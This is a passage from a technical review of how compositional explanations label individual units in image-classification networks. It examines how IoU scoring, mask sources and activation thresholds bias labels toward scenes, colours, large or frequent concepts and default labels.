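| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | about 23% |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 27% | about 28% |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 8% | about 24% |

When beam search missed the best formula, that formula usually involved different concepts from the one it returned, often joined by AND or AND NOT. For unit 30 in ResNet-18, the best formula is "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", with an IoU of 0.100. Beam search returned a list of three scenes that scored 0.088, presumably because "table AND dining room" did not score well enough by itself to stay in the beam.

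That difference is unusually large. Among units where the two methods disagreed, the optimal formulas raised the average IoU by only 0.004 in ResNet-18, 0.003 in AlexNet and 0.002 in DenseNet-161. Beam search therefore gets close to the highest score, but it often returns the wrong formula.

### Why the optimum can still mislead

Small differences in IoU can separate very different descriptions. La Rosa and Gilpin give these examples from ResNet-18:

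| Unit | Beam search | IoU | Optimal formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.0435 | (pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool | 0.0466 |
| 41 | (butcher's shop OR rubble) OR meat | 0.0687 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |

For unit 39, the beam-search formula describes bedding, while the optimal one adds pool tables and swimming pools. The unit may respond to all of these, but the scores differ by only 0.003, which is poor evidence for this, and a different set of photographs could reverse the order. For unit 41, the difference is only 0.0004. The algorithm guarantees the highest score on one dataset, and La Rosa and Gilpin say that optimality in this sense is separate from interpretability.

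Two formulas can also have identical masks but suggest different behaviour. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so nobody has tested this. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" covers the same pixels without suggesting this. Both formulas get the same IoU, so a researcher would have to check which combinations the dataset contains, or make new images of the missing ones.

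The optimum also depends on the search, which adds one concept at a time, up to three different concepts, and uses one activation threshold and one list of labels. La Rosa and Gilpin note that a unit can have several formulas with equal or nearly equal scores but different concepts, especially if it responds to many things. They suggest allowing longer formulas or returning every formula within a set distance of the best score, although either would give the reader more to interpret.

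## Large, frequent and coarse concepts

Finding the formula with the highest IoU is of little use if the score is biased towards the wrong kind of concept. People usually suspect that IoU favours large, common or vague concepts. This suspicion combines four effects with different causes, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

| Effect | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
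| Whole-image labels | A unit active on small areas gets a label such as "bedroom", whose mask fills the image | Measured on 512 units of ResNet-18 |
| Small objects | A coarse grid can't match a small outline, so small objects score low | Geometry, segmentation research and one study of activation maps |
| Frequency | A concept in few images loses to one in many | Arithmetic only |
| Coarse vocabulary | The list has "chair" but not "stool leg" | Measured, although the masks changed along with the vocabulary |

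### Scene labels for units active on small areas

Harth (2022), in *Understanding Individual Neurons of ResNet Through Improved Compositional Formulas*, searched for length-3 formulas for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. He kept Mu and Andreas's ADE20K images, three logical operators and 0.5 per cent threshold, but worked on the units' own 7 by 7 grid. Each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels of a 112 by 112 concept mask. An outlined concept counts as present in a cell if it covers at least 100 of the 256 pixels, while a scene label fills all 49 cells or none.

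Only 52 of the 512 formulas contained no scene. Another 146 contained one, 196 contained two, and 118 consisted of three scenes. Scenes therefore made up 58 per cent of the concepts in the formulas.

The units' activity does little to explain this. Units with three scenes in their formula were inactive in 94.7 per cent of images, and in the rest they were mostly active on a small part of the picture. Units with no scenes in their formula behaved almost identically, and were inactive in 94.5 per cent of images. Since every unit is active on 0.5 per cent of all cells, a unit described by three scenes is active on average on about 4.6 of the 49 cells when it is active at all, compared with 4.5 for a unit described by none.

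Scene labels therefore don't identify units that respond to whole scenes, though they may still correctly describe where a unit is active. For example, a unit could respond to something small that occurs only in bedrooms and that the annotators didn't outline. "Bedroom" would then be the best available label.

The rule for widening a label explains why scenes do so well. Suppose a unit is active in 60 per cent of bedrooms, on 4.6 cells each time, so it is active on 5.6 per cent of the bedrooms' total area. If its current label has an IoU of 0.05, adding any new area raises the score if the unit is active on more than 4.8 per cent of it. Adding "OR bedroom" therefore raises the score even though the unit is inactive on more than nine tenths of the added area, which is possible only because the score was so low to begin with.

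### Subtracting the random overlap

Harth's remedy is a score called ImRoU, short for "intersection minus random intersection over union". For each image, it estimates how many cells the unit and the label would share if the label's cells were scattered at random over that image. It then subtracts a fraction r of this number from the real overlap:

ImRoU = Σ (shared cells − r × active cells × label cells / 49) / |M ∪ C|

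The sum runs over all images. In Harth's example, the unit is active on 14 cells of an image, the label covers 21, and they share 7. Random placement would give 14 × 21 / 49 = 6 shared cells. With r = 0.75, the image contributes 7 − 0.75 × 6 = 2.5 to the numerator instead of 7. The union is 28 cells, so if this were the only image, the score would fall from 0.25 to 0.09.

Harth then divides this score by the highest score any label could reach for the same unit. In the example, a label identical to the unit's 14 cells would score (14 − 3)/14, or 0.79, so the final value is 0.11. This division makes units easier to compare but does not change how one unit's labels rank.

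Subtracting the whole random overlap (r = 1) would give every scene a score of 0, even for a unit that was active in every bedroom and nowhere else. A scene label covers all 49 cells, so its random overlap with the 14 active cells is 14 × 49 / 49 = 14, the same as its real overlap. With r = 0.75, a scene keeps a quarter of its ordinary IoU before the final division.

The correction greatly reduced the number of scenes. Harth also tested three new operators, which appear in the last two columns of the table. CLOSE TO keeps the cells of one concept that lie within two cells of another concept. WITH keeps a concept's cells if the other concept appears anywhere in the image, and EXPAND adds a cell when at least three of its neighbours belong to the concept.

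| Scenes in the formula | IoU | ImRoU | IoU, new operators | ImRoU, new operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 331 | 120 | 398 |
| 1 | 146 | 153 | 197 | 100 |
| 2 | 196 | 23 | 136 | 14 |
| 3 | 118 | 5 | 59 | 0 |

With the original operators, ImRoU reduced the share of scenes among the concepts from 58 to 14 per cent. ImRoU cuts every scene's score by design, so this fall is not independent evidence that the scene labels were wrong. The result for ordinary IoU with the new operators is more informative, because the share of scenes fell to 42 per cent without this correction. Harth suggests that formulas that fit better will use fewer scenes even without a penalty, as the widening rule also predicts.

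The choice of r can change a unit's label, because r in effect sets how much the score depends on matching the right images and how much on matching the right place within them. For the earlier unit, "bedroom" beat "bed" by 0.157 to 0.083. Suppose that all the bedroom images are alike, so that beds fill 5 per cent of each. Before the final division, r = 0.75 gives "bed" 0.054 and "bedroom" 0.039, so the label changes. With r = 0.5, "bedroom" still wins by 0.079 to 0.064. The switch comes at about r = 0.63, and the unit's behaviour doesn't show which side of this value is correct.

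Fong and Vedaldi avoided the problem by leaving out scene concepts, but a unit that responds to a whole scene then can't be matched to the right concept.

### Small objects on a coarse grid

Suppose a grid has cells 16 pixels square, and an object 8 pixels square lies inside one of them. The object covers 64 of the cell's 256 pixels. If a unit is active only in that cell, and the whole cell counts as active, the IoU is 64/256, or 0.25, which is the highest score any response on this grid can get for this object.

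The object's position can make this worse. If it sits where four cells meet, a unit active in all four scores 64/1,024, or 0.06, and a unit active in only one scores 16/304, or 0.05. Moving the camera slightly could therefore reduce the best possible score by three quarters, although the unit detects the object equally well.

The limit depends on how the program handles the two resolutions. Harth shrinks the concept masks to the grid and sets a minimum of 100 pixels, so an object of 64 pixels disappears. In Network Dissection, the active patch grows with the strength of the response, so a very strong response to a small object scores worse than a moderate one. For a single activation centred on the same 64-pixel object, with zeros around it, the IoU is about 0.35 if the activation is 25 per cent above the threshold, 0.41 if it is twice the threshold, and 0.13 if it is five times the threshold.

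Researchers in image segmentation have studied the relation between IoU and object size more closely. In *Boundary IoU*, Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021) compared outlines that different people drew around the same objects. Two outlines of a fridge had an IoU of 0.97, while two outlines of a wing with less than a hundredth of the fridge's area had an IoU of 0.81, although the gap between the outlines was about as wide in both cases. An object's area grows with the square of its width, but the length of its edge grows only in proportion to the width, so the same error at the edge lowers IoU less for a larger object.

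When Cheng and colleagues enlarged and shrank correct masks by a fixed number of pixels, the IoU fell much further for small objects than for large ones. This difference is unfair because people don't draw large objects less precisely. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which two people's outlines of the same object seldom differed by more than 1 per cent of the image's diagonal, whatever the object's size.

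Their alternative, Boundary IoU, counts only the pixels of each mask that lie close to its edge, within 2 per cent of the image's diagonal in their tests. It gives 0.87 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing. It would work poorly for scoring neurons, though, because almost every unit would score badly whatever it responded to. In an image 224 pixels square, 2 per cent of the diagonal is about 6 pixels, while each value in ResNet-18's last layer stands for an area 32 pixels wide.

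The underlying finding applies to neurons because it follows from the formula. A coarse grid makes the errors larger. A mask that is off by half a cell is off by 16 pixels, whereas human annotators would seldom differ by more than about 3 pixels in an image of this size.

*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* comes closer to testing this on neurons. The study trained weighted combinations of filters, as in *Net2Vec*, to mark legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in AlexNet, VGG-16 and Mask R-CNN, a network that detects objects. It then grouped the people in the photographs by apparent height, from distant to close, and scored each group separately. IoU differed between the groups no more than expected, given that the measure is harsher on small objects. The networks seemed to represent distant and close body parts in much the same way.

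A low score for a small object may therefore reflect the measure more than the network. The evidence is indirect, because the study scored combinations of filters instead of single units. Its masks were also rough, because a program drew each hand or foot as a dot at a marked joint. Hands and feet scored poorly in AlexNet and VGG-16, and the study gives these masks and the low resolution as possible reasons.

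The study also shows that a low score can mean little for a small concept. *Net2Vec* reported average IoUs below 0.05 for parts of objects, and a mask that marks every pixel of every image can reach such values, because its IoU equals the concept's share of the counted area. A unit in Network Dissection can't get a score this way, because its threshold leaves only 0.5 per cent of the dataset active.

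### Large and small examples of one concept

Object size also affects the score within a concept. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, distinguish class imbalance, where some classes appear more often than others, from size imbalance, where some objects fill more pixels than others. In one street photograph, the front wheel of a car covers about 600,000 pixels, while a whole car in another photograph from the same dataset covers about 1,000. When a program adds up the pixels of all images before dividing intersection by union, the wheel counts as much as 600 cars of that size.

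This affects which cars determine the score for "car", as in the earlier example of the unit labelled "road". It doesn't by itself give "car" an advantage over a smaller concept such as "button", because each concept has its own sum.

Wang and colleagues propose scoring each image separately or, where the annotations allow it, each object. A segmentation mask doesn't show which object a wrongly predicted background pixel belongs to, so they divide these pixels among the objects in proportion to the objects' sizes. Suppose an image contains one car of 900 pixels and one of 100, and a prediction covers 450 pixels of the large car, none of the small one, and 100 pixels of background. The IoU for the image is 450/1,100, or 0.41. When the cars are scored separately, the large one is assigned 90 of the background pixels and scores 450/(900 + 90), or 0.45. The small one scores 0, so the average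 is 0.23.

They trained 15 segmentation networks and tested them on 12 datasets. Scores typically fell as the measure became more detailed, although scoring by image and scoring by object usually gave similar results. A network with a moderate average could still fail completely on some images. On one dataset, the networks' average scores per image ranged from 46 to 60 per cent, yet every network scored 0 on the worst 1 per cent of images for each class. Replacing the summed score with the average changed the ranking of the networks only slightly.

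That last result fits the claim by Bau and colleagues that IoU can rank networks reliably, but it is little evidence about how well IoU chooses labels. Choosing a label means comparing different concepts for one unit, which no segmentation benchmark does. Wang and colleagues' average also skips images that don't contain the class, so, like the *Net2Vec* formula, it doesn't count a unit's responses to those images.

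### Rare concepts

A concept's total area in the dataset depends on how much of an image it fills and how many images contain it. IoU uses only this total, so a rare concept is at the same disadvantage as a small one. Suppose a unit responds equally well to lamps and kettles. Each object fills 5 per cent of any image it appears in, and the unit is active on 40 per cent of the object's area. Lamps appear in 1,000 images and kettles in 100. On Broden, the threshold gives this unit, like any other, an active area equal to 317 whole images.

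| | Lamp | Kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the object | 1,000 | 100 |
| Object's area, in whole images | 50 | 5 |
| Active area on the object, in whole images | 20 | 2 |
| Concept coverage | 40% | 40% |
| Union, in whole images | 347 | 320 |
| IoU | 0.058 | 0.006 |

The unit counts as a lamp detector, while "kettle" scores far below the cut-off of 0.04. The overlap with kettles is a tenth as large, but the union hardly shrinks, because it still includes everything else the unit responds to across the dataset.

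Ten times as much of the unit's activity falls on lamps as on kettles because people collected more photographs of lamps. This ratio could be used to defend the result, but it doesn't measure how the network treats kettles. With equal numbers of lamp and kettle photographs, the two labels would tie.

The fixed activation threshold contributes as much as the IoU formula to the bias towards large, frequent concepts. A segmentation network can mark very few pixels when a class is rare, so its IoU for that class can still approach 1. Network Dissection counts each unit as active on 0.5 per cent of the dataset, even if the thing it responds to most strongly fills far less. This limits the IoU that a rare concept can reach, so an object that fills 5 per cent of its images needs to appear in at least 253 of them to have any chance of a detector, and one that fills 1 per cent needs 1,266. These numbers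 assume that the program counts every image, and they are somewhat lower when it skips images without object labels.

A scene can be much rarer than an object and still compete with it, because a scene label covers the whole image. The average scene in Broden appears in only 38 images, but it covers as much total area as an object that fills 7.7 per cent of each of 491 images, the average number of images for an object.

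Nobody seems to have measured how strongly a concept's frequency affects the labels of real units. The nearest evidence is in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, which reports that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while dozens of units can match "airplane". A score biased against rare concepts would produce this pattern, but so would a network whose task didn't require most of the concepts on the list.

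A simple, direct test would be to remove nine tenths of the images containing a common object, leave the network unchanged, and count how many units lose that label. If the labels described the network, few should change. In the example above, removing nine tenths of the lamp images would lower the score for "lamp" to about that for "kettle".

The formula in *Net2Vec* removes this disadvantage because it counts only images that contain the concept. If the rest of the unit's activity is spread evenly over the dataset, lamps and kettles both score 0.37.

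### When the list has no word for it

A concept can also score low because it is broader than what the unit responds to, as with the stool-leg unit that Zhou and colleagues describe. Suppose such a unit is active on 100 pixels, 50 of them on stool legs and the other 50 outside anything labelled "chair". Stool legs cover 80 pixels in total, and everything labelled "chair" covers 800.

| | "Stool leg" | "Chair" |
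|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 50% | 50% |
| Concept coverage | 63% | 6% |
| IoU | 50/130 = 0.38 | 50/850 = 0.06 |

The unit looks like a weak chair detector but is a good stool-leg detector. IoU correctly gave the vague label a low score. No other way of combining the areas could have produced "stool leg", because the phrase wasn't on the list of concepts.

Harth's small user study suggests that this is a common problem. Two people each studied a unit's activations for 40 minutes and then drew where they expected it to be active in 60 new images. Between them they covered four units, and their drawings scored higher than the best formulas on all four, by about a quarter on average. One unit, according to its annotator, responded to the front left pocket of a pool table, among other things. Other descriptions included the part of a bed where someone would sit and the area where a person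 could sit and reach a table.

Some of these descriptions need new annotations, and others need new operators, such as "left of". The study used only two people and four units, so it can't show how many units have this problem. It does show that a person can sometimes find a pattern that a formula made from Broden's concepts misses.

*Open-vocabulary segmentation* can extend the list of concepts without anyone drawing more masks by hand. The user types in any concepts, and a model marks where each appears. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* uses such models to produce the concept masks and then searches for length-3 formulas as usual. In one example, a unit seemed to respond to shop windows, which ADE20K doesn't label, so the search had returned a group of labels for brand names, with an IoU of 0.093. The score rose when the researchers added the missing concepts.

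The model assigns every pixel to one concept on a list, so adding a concept can change the masks of all the others. If no concept on the list fits a pixel, the model still assigns it one, which introduces errors into the masks. The researchers reduced this problem by adding catch-all concepts such as "background", and they kept broad and narrow terms such as "animal" and "cat" on separate lists.

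### How much a finer list helps

The clearest test used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. The researchers compared two sets of masks for its 2,048 units. One set came from a model limited to the categories of COCO, a dataset of everyday objects, and the other from CAT-Seg, an open-vocabulary model given a list that included species, colours, shapes and bird parts. They also ran the finer list through OpenSeed, an open-vocabulary model with the same training dataset and backbone as the limited one.

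The study divides each unit's activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest, instead of using a single threshold. The values in the table are averages for the highest range. The last column is activation coverage divided by concept coverage, which is approximately the size of the label's mask relative to the unit's active area.

| Masks | IoU | Activation coverage | Concept coverage | Label's area relative to active area |
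|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to COCO's categories | 0.029 | 67% | 3% | 20 |
| OpenSeed, finer list | 0.042 | 17% | 6% | 2.8 |
| CAT-Seg, finer list | 0.077 | 19% | 13% | 1.4 |

With the limited vocabulary, every formula contained "bird". The label was correct for most of the unit's activity but covered an area about 20 times as large as the unit's active area. The finer vocabulary raised the score to 0.042 with OpenSeed and to 0.077 with CAT-Seg, so part of the larger gain probably came from CAT-Seg's better masks. In this range, IoU gave the coarse concept a low score, and it was chosen only when nothing more precise was available. In the lowest range, however, the limited vocabulary scored higher than the finer one with CAT-Seg, 0.388 against 0.357.

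Human raters were more lenient. The researchers asked 100 participants to rate from 1 to 5 how many of a formula's concepts matched the level of detail in the highlighted areas. Formulas from the limited vocabulary averaged 3.22 and those from the finer list 3.27, even though some highlighted areas showed only heads or wings. When participants judged whether the concepts were useful for telling species apart, the limited vocabulary averaged 2.59 and the finer list 4.30. The researchers suggest that a one-word label forces people to choose between "all" and "none", and that people hesitate to reject "bird" in a picture of a bird. This is another reason to be cautious about the earlier rating study, in which people accepted most of the scene labels.

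### Larger masks, higher scores

On images that people had already annotated in detail, changing the source of the masks made little difference. The researchers scored 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using the validation images of ADE20K. In the highest range, the average IoU was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with CAT-Seg's, and in the lowest it was 0.219 and 0.212. (For the middle range, the paper's main results repeat the values of the range below. Its appendix gives 0.102 and 0.105.)

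The labels changed more than the scores. The formulas from the two kinds of masks shared 86 per cent of their concepts in the lowest range but only 56 per cent in the highest. Some differences were small, such as "CD player" in one formula and "video player" in the other.

The scores themselves changed greatly on PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with human masks for far fewer kinds of objects. The researchers used it to test 50 units of the same network with seven sources of masks. The "size" columns again give the label's approximate area relative to the unit's active area.

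| Masks | IoU, lowest range | Concept coverage, lowest | Size, lowest | IoU, highest range | Concept coverage, highest | Size, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.077 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.077 | 11% | 2.3 |
| Limited to COCO | 0.193 | 39% | 0.73 | 0.084 | 11% | 2.6 |
| CAT-Seg | 0.189 | 38% | 0.73 | 0.051 | 6% | 6.2 |
| SCAN | 0.209 | 37% | 0.87 | 0.055 | 6% | 5.4 |
| SED | 0.238 | 37% | 1.1 | 0.051 | 6% | 6.4 |
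| MasQCLIP | 0.269 | 37% | 1.4 | 0.058 | 7% | 4.8 |
| OpenSeed | 0.276 | 37% | 1.4 | 0.057 | 7% | 4.0 |

In the lowest range, IoU more than tripled from the human masks to OpenSeed's, while concept coverage barely changed. IoU rose because the labels grew from a quarter of the active area to 1.4 times that area. This is probably because the human annotators left most of each image blank, whereas the models had to assign a concept to nearly every pixel.

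The increase may not mean that the labels describe the units any better. If a label is unrelated to a unit, its expected concept coverage equals the share of all locations where the unit is active, whatever the label's size. If the lowest range covers slightly more than a third of all locations, chance alone would produce the steady 36 to 39 per cent in the table, and larger masks would raise IoU without any match. The researchers say that the search often falls back on a default label in this range, such as "building" or "person", because nothing matches the activations.

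The reverse happened on ADE20K. MasQCLIP has a built-in "background" category, and in the lowest range its labels covered only about a third of the active area, while human masks covered nearly all of it. IoU fell from 0.219 to 0.112, but concept coverage stayed at 37 per cent.

In the highest range on PASCAL VOC, by contrast, the human labels already covered more than twice the active area. The open-vocabulary models made them four to six times as large, and IoU fell by about a quarter to a third. Concept coverage fell by even more. Larger masks therefore raise the score when the label is smaller than the active area and tend to lower it when the label is already larger. Whether IoU favours large concepts thus depends on how much of the unit's activity the researcher counts.

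## How the activation threshold changes the winning concept

Network Dissection normally counts a unit as active on 0.5 per cent of the dataset. Zhou and colleagues varied this activation quantile from 0.0025 to 0.04 for the units in conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. With the same network, images and concepts, more units got general labels such as colours and textures at looser thresholds. At thresholds tighter than 0.005, the method found fewer objects because the small active areas missed some of them.

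They also followed two units across these thresholds, one that responds to paintings and one that responds to horses. At loose thresholds, "brown" had the highest IoU for both.

A label therefore describes a unit at a particular threshold, which is easy to forget. Zhou and colleagues used labelled units to explain why a network had classified a photograph as "gardening". The labels, such as "person" and "potted plant", came from the top 0.5% of each unit's activations over the whole dataset, but the area marked for each unit came from the top 20% of its activations in that one photograph.

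### Why "brown" wins at a loose threshold

At a quantile of 0.04, a unit is active on eight times as many pixels as at 0.005. This changes both the highest IoU that a concept's size allows and the IoU expected by chance. Suppose horses cover 0.5 per cent of the counted pixels and brown covers 9.1 per cent, the average for Broden's eleven colours.

| Activation quantile | Ceiling for "horse" | Chance level for "horse" | Ceiling for "brown" | Chance level for "brown" |
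|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.0017 | 0.028 | 0.0024 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.055 | 0.0048 |
| 0.04 | 0.125 | 0.0045 | 0.44 | 0.029 |

At a threshold of 0.005, "brown" can't score above 0.055, so "horse" wins if at least 11 per cent of the unit's active pixels lie on horses. At 0.04, "horse" can't score above 0.125 even if the unit covers every horse, so "brown" wins if at least 37 per cent of the active pixels are brown.

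A colour also reaches the detector cut-off, an IoU of 0.04, much more easily at an activation threshold of 0.04 than at 0.005. At 0.005, about 74 per cent of a unit's active pixels must be brown to reach the cut-off. At 0.04, 13 per cent is enough, and 9 per cent would be brown by chance.

The following invented unit shows how the label can change.

| | Quantile 0.005 | Quantile 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
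| Active pixels that lie on horses | 30% | 7.5% |
| Horse pixels where the unit is active | 30% | 60% |
| Active pixels that are brown | 50% | 30% |
| IoU with "horse" | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| IoU with "brown" | 0.03 | 0.10 |

With the looser threshold, the active pixels cover twice as much of the horses, but the score for "horse" falls by more than half because most of the added pixels are outside them. The score for "brown" more than triples, although a smaller share of the active pixels is brown.

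The active pixels are brown about three times as often as they would be by chance, so the label "brown" isn't false here. But the unit is active on 60 per cent of horse pixels and only 13 per cent of brown ones. The score for "horse" is 16 times its chance level, compared with 3.5 times for "brown".

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the painting and horse units are both generally sensitive to brown. That may be right, but a modest preference for brown things would be enough to produce this result.

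### Splitting activations into five ranges

Raising the quantile adds weaker activations to the mask but keeps the strongest ones, so it doesn't show what the weaker ones overlap with on their own. La Rosa and colleagues separated them in Clustered Compositional Explanations, which works as follows for each unit:

1. The program collects the unit's non-zero activations over the whole dataset.
2. It sorts them into five groups with K-means, an algorithm that puts similar values together. The lowest and highest values in each group become the limits of a range.
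3. It makes one neuron mask per range, with a 1 wherever the activation lies between the two limits. The strongest activations therefore count as 0 in the masks for lower ranges.
4. It runs a beam search on each mask and returns the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU.

La Rosa and colleagues preferred K-means to fixed percentiles because a percentile could split the activations for one concept, such as "car", between two ranges. However, K-means groups activations by value alone, so the activations in a group don't necessarily share a meaning. The researchers chose five groups because using more mostly produced the same labels again and gave slightly lower scores.

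The table shows their average results for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The bottom row is for the usual method, also with formulas of length 3.

| Activations | IoU | Activation coverage | Concept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% |
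| Top 0.5 per cent | 0.08 | 15% | 18% |

The lowest activations have three times the IoU of the highest, so by IoU alone, the method describes a unit best where the unit responds most weakly.

### Default labels

The formulas for the lowest range were nearly the same for every unit. They were usually lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or mixtures of colours and very common things, such as "black OR blue OR sky". La Rosa and colleagues also applied the method to untrained networks and got labels of this kind in all five ranges. They call these *default labels*, because the search returns them when the activations are random.

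A range with a default label is *unspecialized*. La Rosa and colleagues take this to mean that the unit either doesn't recognise any specific concept in that range or ignores the concepts there. The default label is the same in both cases.

The search ends up with these labels because, when a range has no connection to any concept, the IoU expected by chance rises with the size of the label. The search therefore uses OR to join the largest concepts it can find. For a range that covers 34 per cent of the pixels and a label that covers 54 per cent, chance alone would give an IoU of 0.26, which is about the average in the lowest range.

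Default labels therefore depend on which masks the search can use, as with "building" and "person" in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*.

La Rosa and colleagues counted unspecialized ranges in 128 units each from ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161. The ResNet-18 layer replaces negative activations with zero, but the DenseNet-161 layer keeps them, so its near-zero activations fall in the middle ranges. The IoU figures for DenseNet-161 come from a separate sample of 50 units.

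| Range | Unspecialized in ResNet-18 | IoU in ResNet-18 | Unspecialized in DenseNet-161 | IoU in DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.27 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 | 60% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 | 95% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.11 |

In both networks, IoU is highest for activations near zero, where default labels are most common. In DenseNet-161, strongly negative activations get specific labels about as often as strongly positive ones. A threshold that keeps only the highest activations therefore misses the middle and negative end of the range.

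These results also show that an IoU from one threshold can't be compared directly with an IoU from another. The 0.27 for a default label is higher than most scores for object detectors, but close to what random activations would produce. La Rosa and Gilpin's search for the best possible formula can become much slower for unspecialized ranges, because so many combinations of concepts have similar scores. They suggest using ordinary beam search first and looking for the best formula only in units that seem interpretable.

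### More specific labels at higher activations

Above the unspecialized ranges in ResNet-18, labels tended to become more specific as activations rose. La Rosa and colleagues call this *progressive specialization*. For example, unit 455 responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Lower activations often lie around the object that the highest activations mark, so they overlap with its surroundings, such as buildings or sky.

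Some of this pattern probably comes from how the program enlarges the activation map. Interpolation fills the space between a strong activation and a neighbouring zero with intermediate values, which puts a ring of weaker activations around each strong one. The ring would overlap with the object's surroundings even if the network didn't respond to them separately.

Other units respond to unrelated things at different levels of activation. The labels for unit 368, for example, include windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged that about 85 per cent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their five ranges. Mu and Andreas had put the share at 31 per cent for the highest activations alone. Both figures rest on the researchers' own judgement, but it isn't surprising that units look less consistent when the analysis includes more of their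 activity.

La Rosa and colleagues also tested whether mask size alone could explain the change from objects to colours. For 100 units, they started with the top 0.5 per cent of activations and widened the range in steps to the top 50 per cent. They then did the same upwards from just above zero. The winning concepts tended to shift from objects to colours as the range widened.

They give two reasons why size isn't the whole explanation. One is that colours and objects have similar average areas, yet widening the activation range affects them in opposite ways. This is unconvincing, because IoU depends on a concept's total area in the dataset. The average colour covers 9.1 per cent of all pixels, whereas the average object must cover far less because there are hundreds of objects. Their areas can be similar only within the images that contain them.

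The other reason is better. High and low activation ranges of equal size gave different mixtures of labels, so the difference must come from where the activations lie, not from the size of the range. But this doesn't show that units recognise different concepts at each level, because weak activations scattered at random would also get different labels from strong ones that lie on objects.

### How much of a unit's effect comes from its highest activations

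A label for the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations would describe the unit almost completely if the network hardly used the rest. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They set the output of one unit at a time to zero and measured how the network's answers changed on 50,000 images.

For each image, they calculated the unit's *impact*, I. This is the average of two quantities: how much the unit helps accuracy, as a share of all the network's correct answers, and how much it reduces the network's prediction error (its loss), as a share of the total error. They then ranked the images by the unit's average activation and calculated how much of the total impact came from a fraction β at the top:

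TI(β) = Σ |I| over the top β of images / Σ |I| over all images

If every image mattered equally, the top 10 per cent would account for 10 per cent of the impact.

| Images with the highest activation | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
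| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

The highest activations matter more than average. In the last group of layers, an image in the top 0.2 per cent has about ten times the average impact, but these images are so few that they account for only 2 per cent of the total impact.

Oikarinen and Weng say that Network Dissection has a similar problem because it explains only the top 0.5 per cent of activations by location. The percentages aren't directly comparable, since a unit's top locations can be spread over many more than 0.5 per cent of the images. In the ResNet-18 that Harth studied, the top locations fell in about 5 per cent of images. If ResNet-50 is similar, and these are also the images with the highest average activation, they would account for 14 to 39 per cent of a late unit's impact, which is much more than 2 per cent but still less than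 half.

The impact measure may also overstate the importance of weak activations. It adds up absolute changes, so thousands of tiny shifts in the network's confidence can outweigh a few changed answers. Setting a unit to zero removes its whole activation map, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of strong and weak activations within an image.

La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed.

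| Masked activations | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Top 0.5 per cent | 12.9% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 13.8% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |

They conclude that the network uses the full spectrum of activations, including the lowest range, even though nearly all of that range's labels are default labels. But the top 0.5 per cent of activations has an unusually large effect for its size. Masking it changed about as many predictions as masking much larger sets. Masking the entire highest range, which includes these top activations, changed less than one percentage point more of the predictions.

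### Choosing a threshold

Zhou and colleagues chose a tight threshold to reveal what distinguishes one unit from another. This makes sense when the aim is to find units that respond most strongly to a particular kind of thing. Labeling the two units "painting" and "horse" tells a reader more than labeling both "brown", and strong activations have the most effect relative to their area. Counting every activation would also include the near-zero ones, for which the search mostly returns default labels.

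A label based on a unit's highest activations can be correct but leave out other things the unit responds to. Unit 136 in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. Someone who used a label that mentioned only snow and skiing to predict when the unit was active would be wrong about many ordinary photographs.

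Zhou and colleagues showed that much looser thresholds produce vaguer labels and that tighter ones miss objects. This supports a value near 0.005 but doesn't establish that 0.005 is the correct one. The original group's 2020 paper used 0.01. La Rosa and Gilpin describe both the 0.005 quantile and clustered ranges as typical choices.

Giving each range its own formula covers more of a unit's behaviour, but Oikarinen and Weng object that 15 concepts per unit, interacting in complicated ways, are hard to understand. Leaving out default labels would reduce the number only to about 11 in ResNet-18, where an average of 1.3 of the five ranges are unspecialized. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a unit by a weighted sum of concepts that predicts how strongly the unit responds, which requires no threshold.

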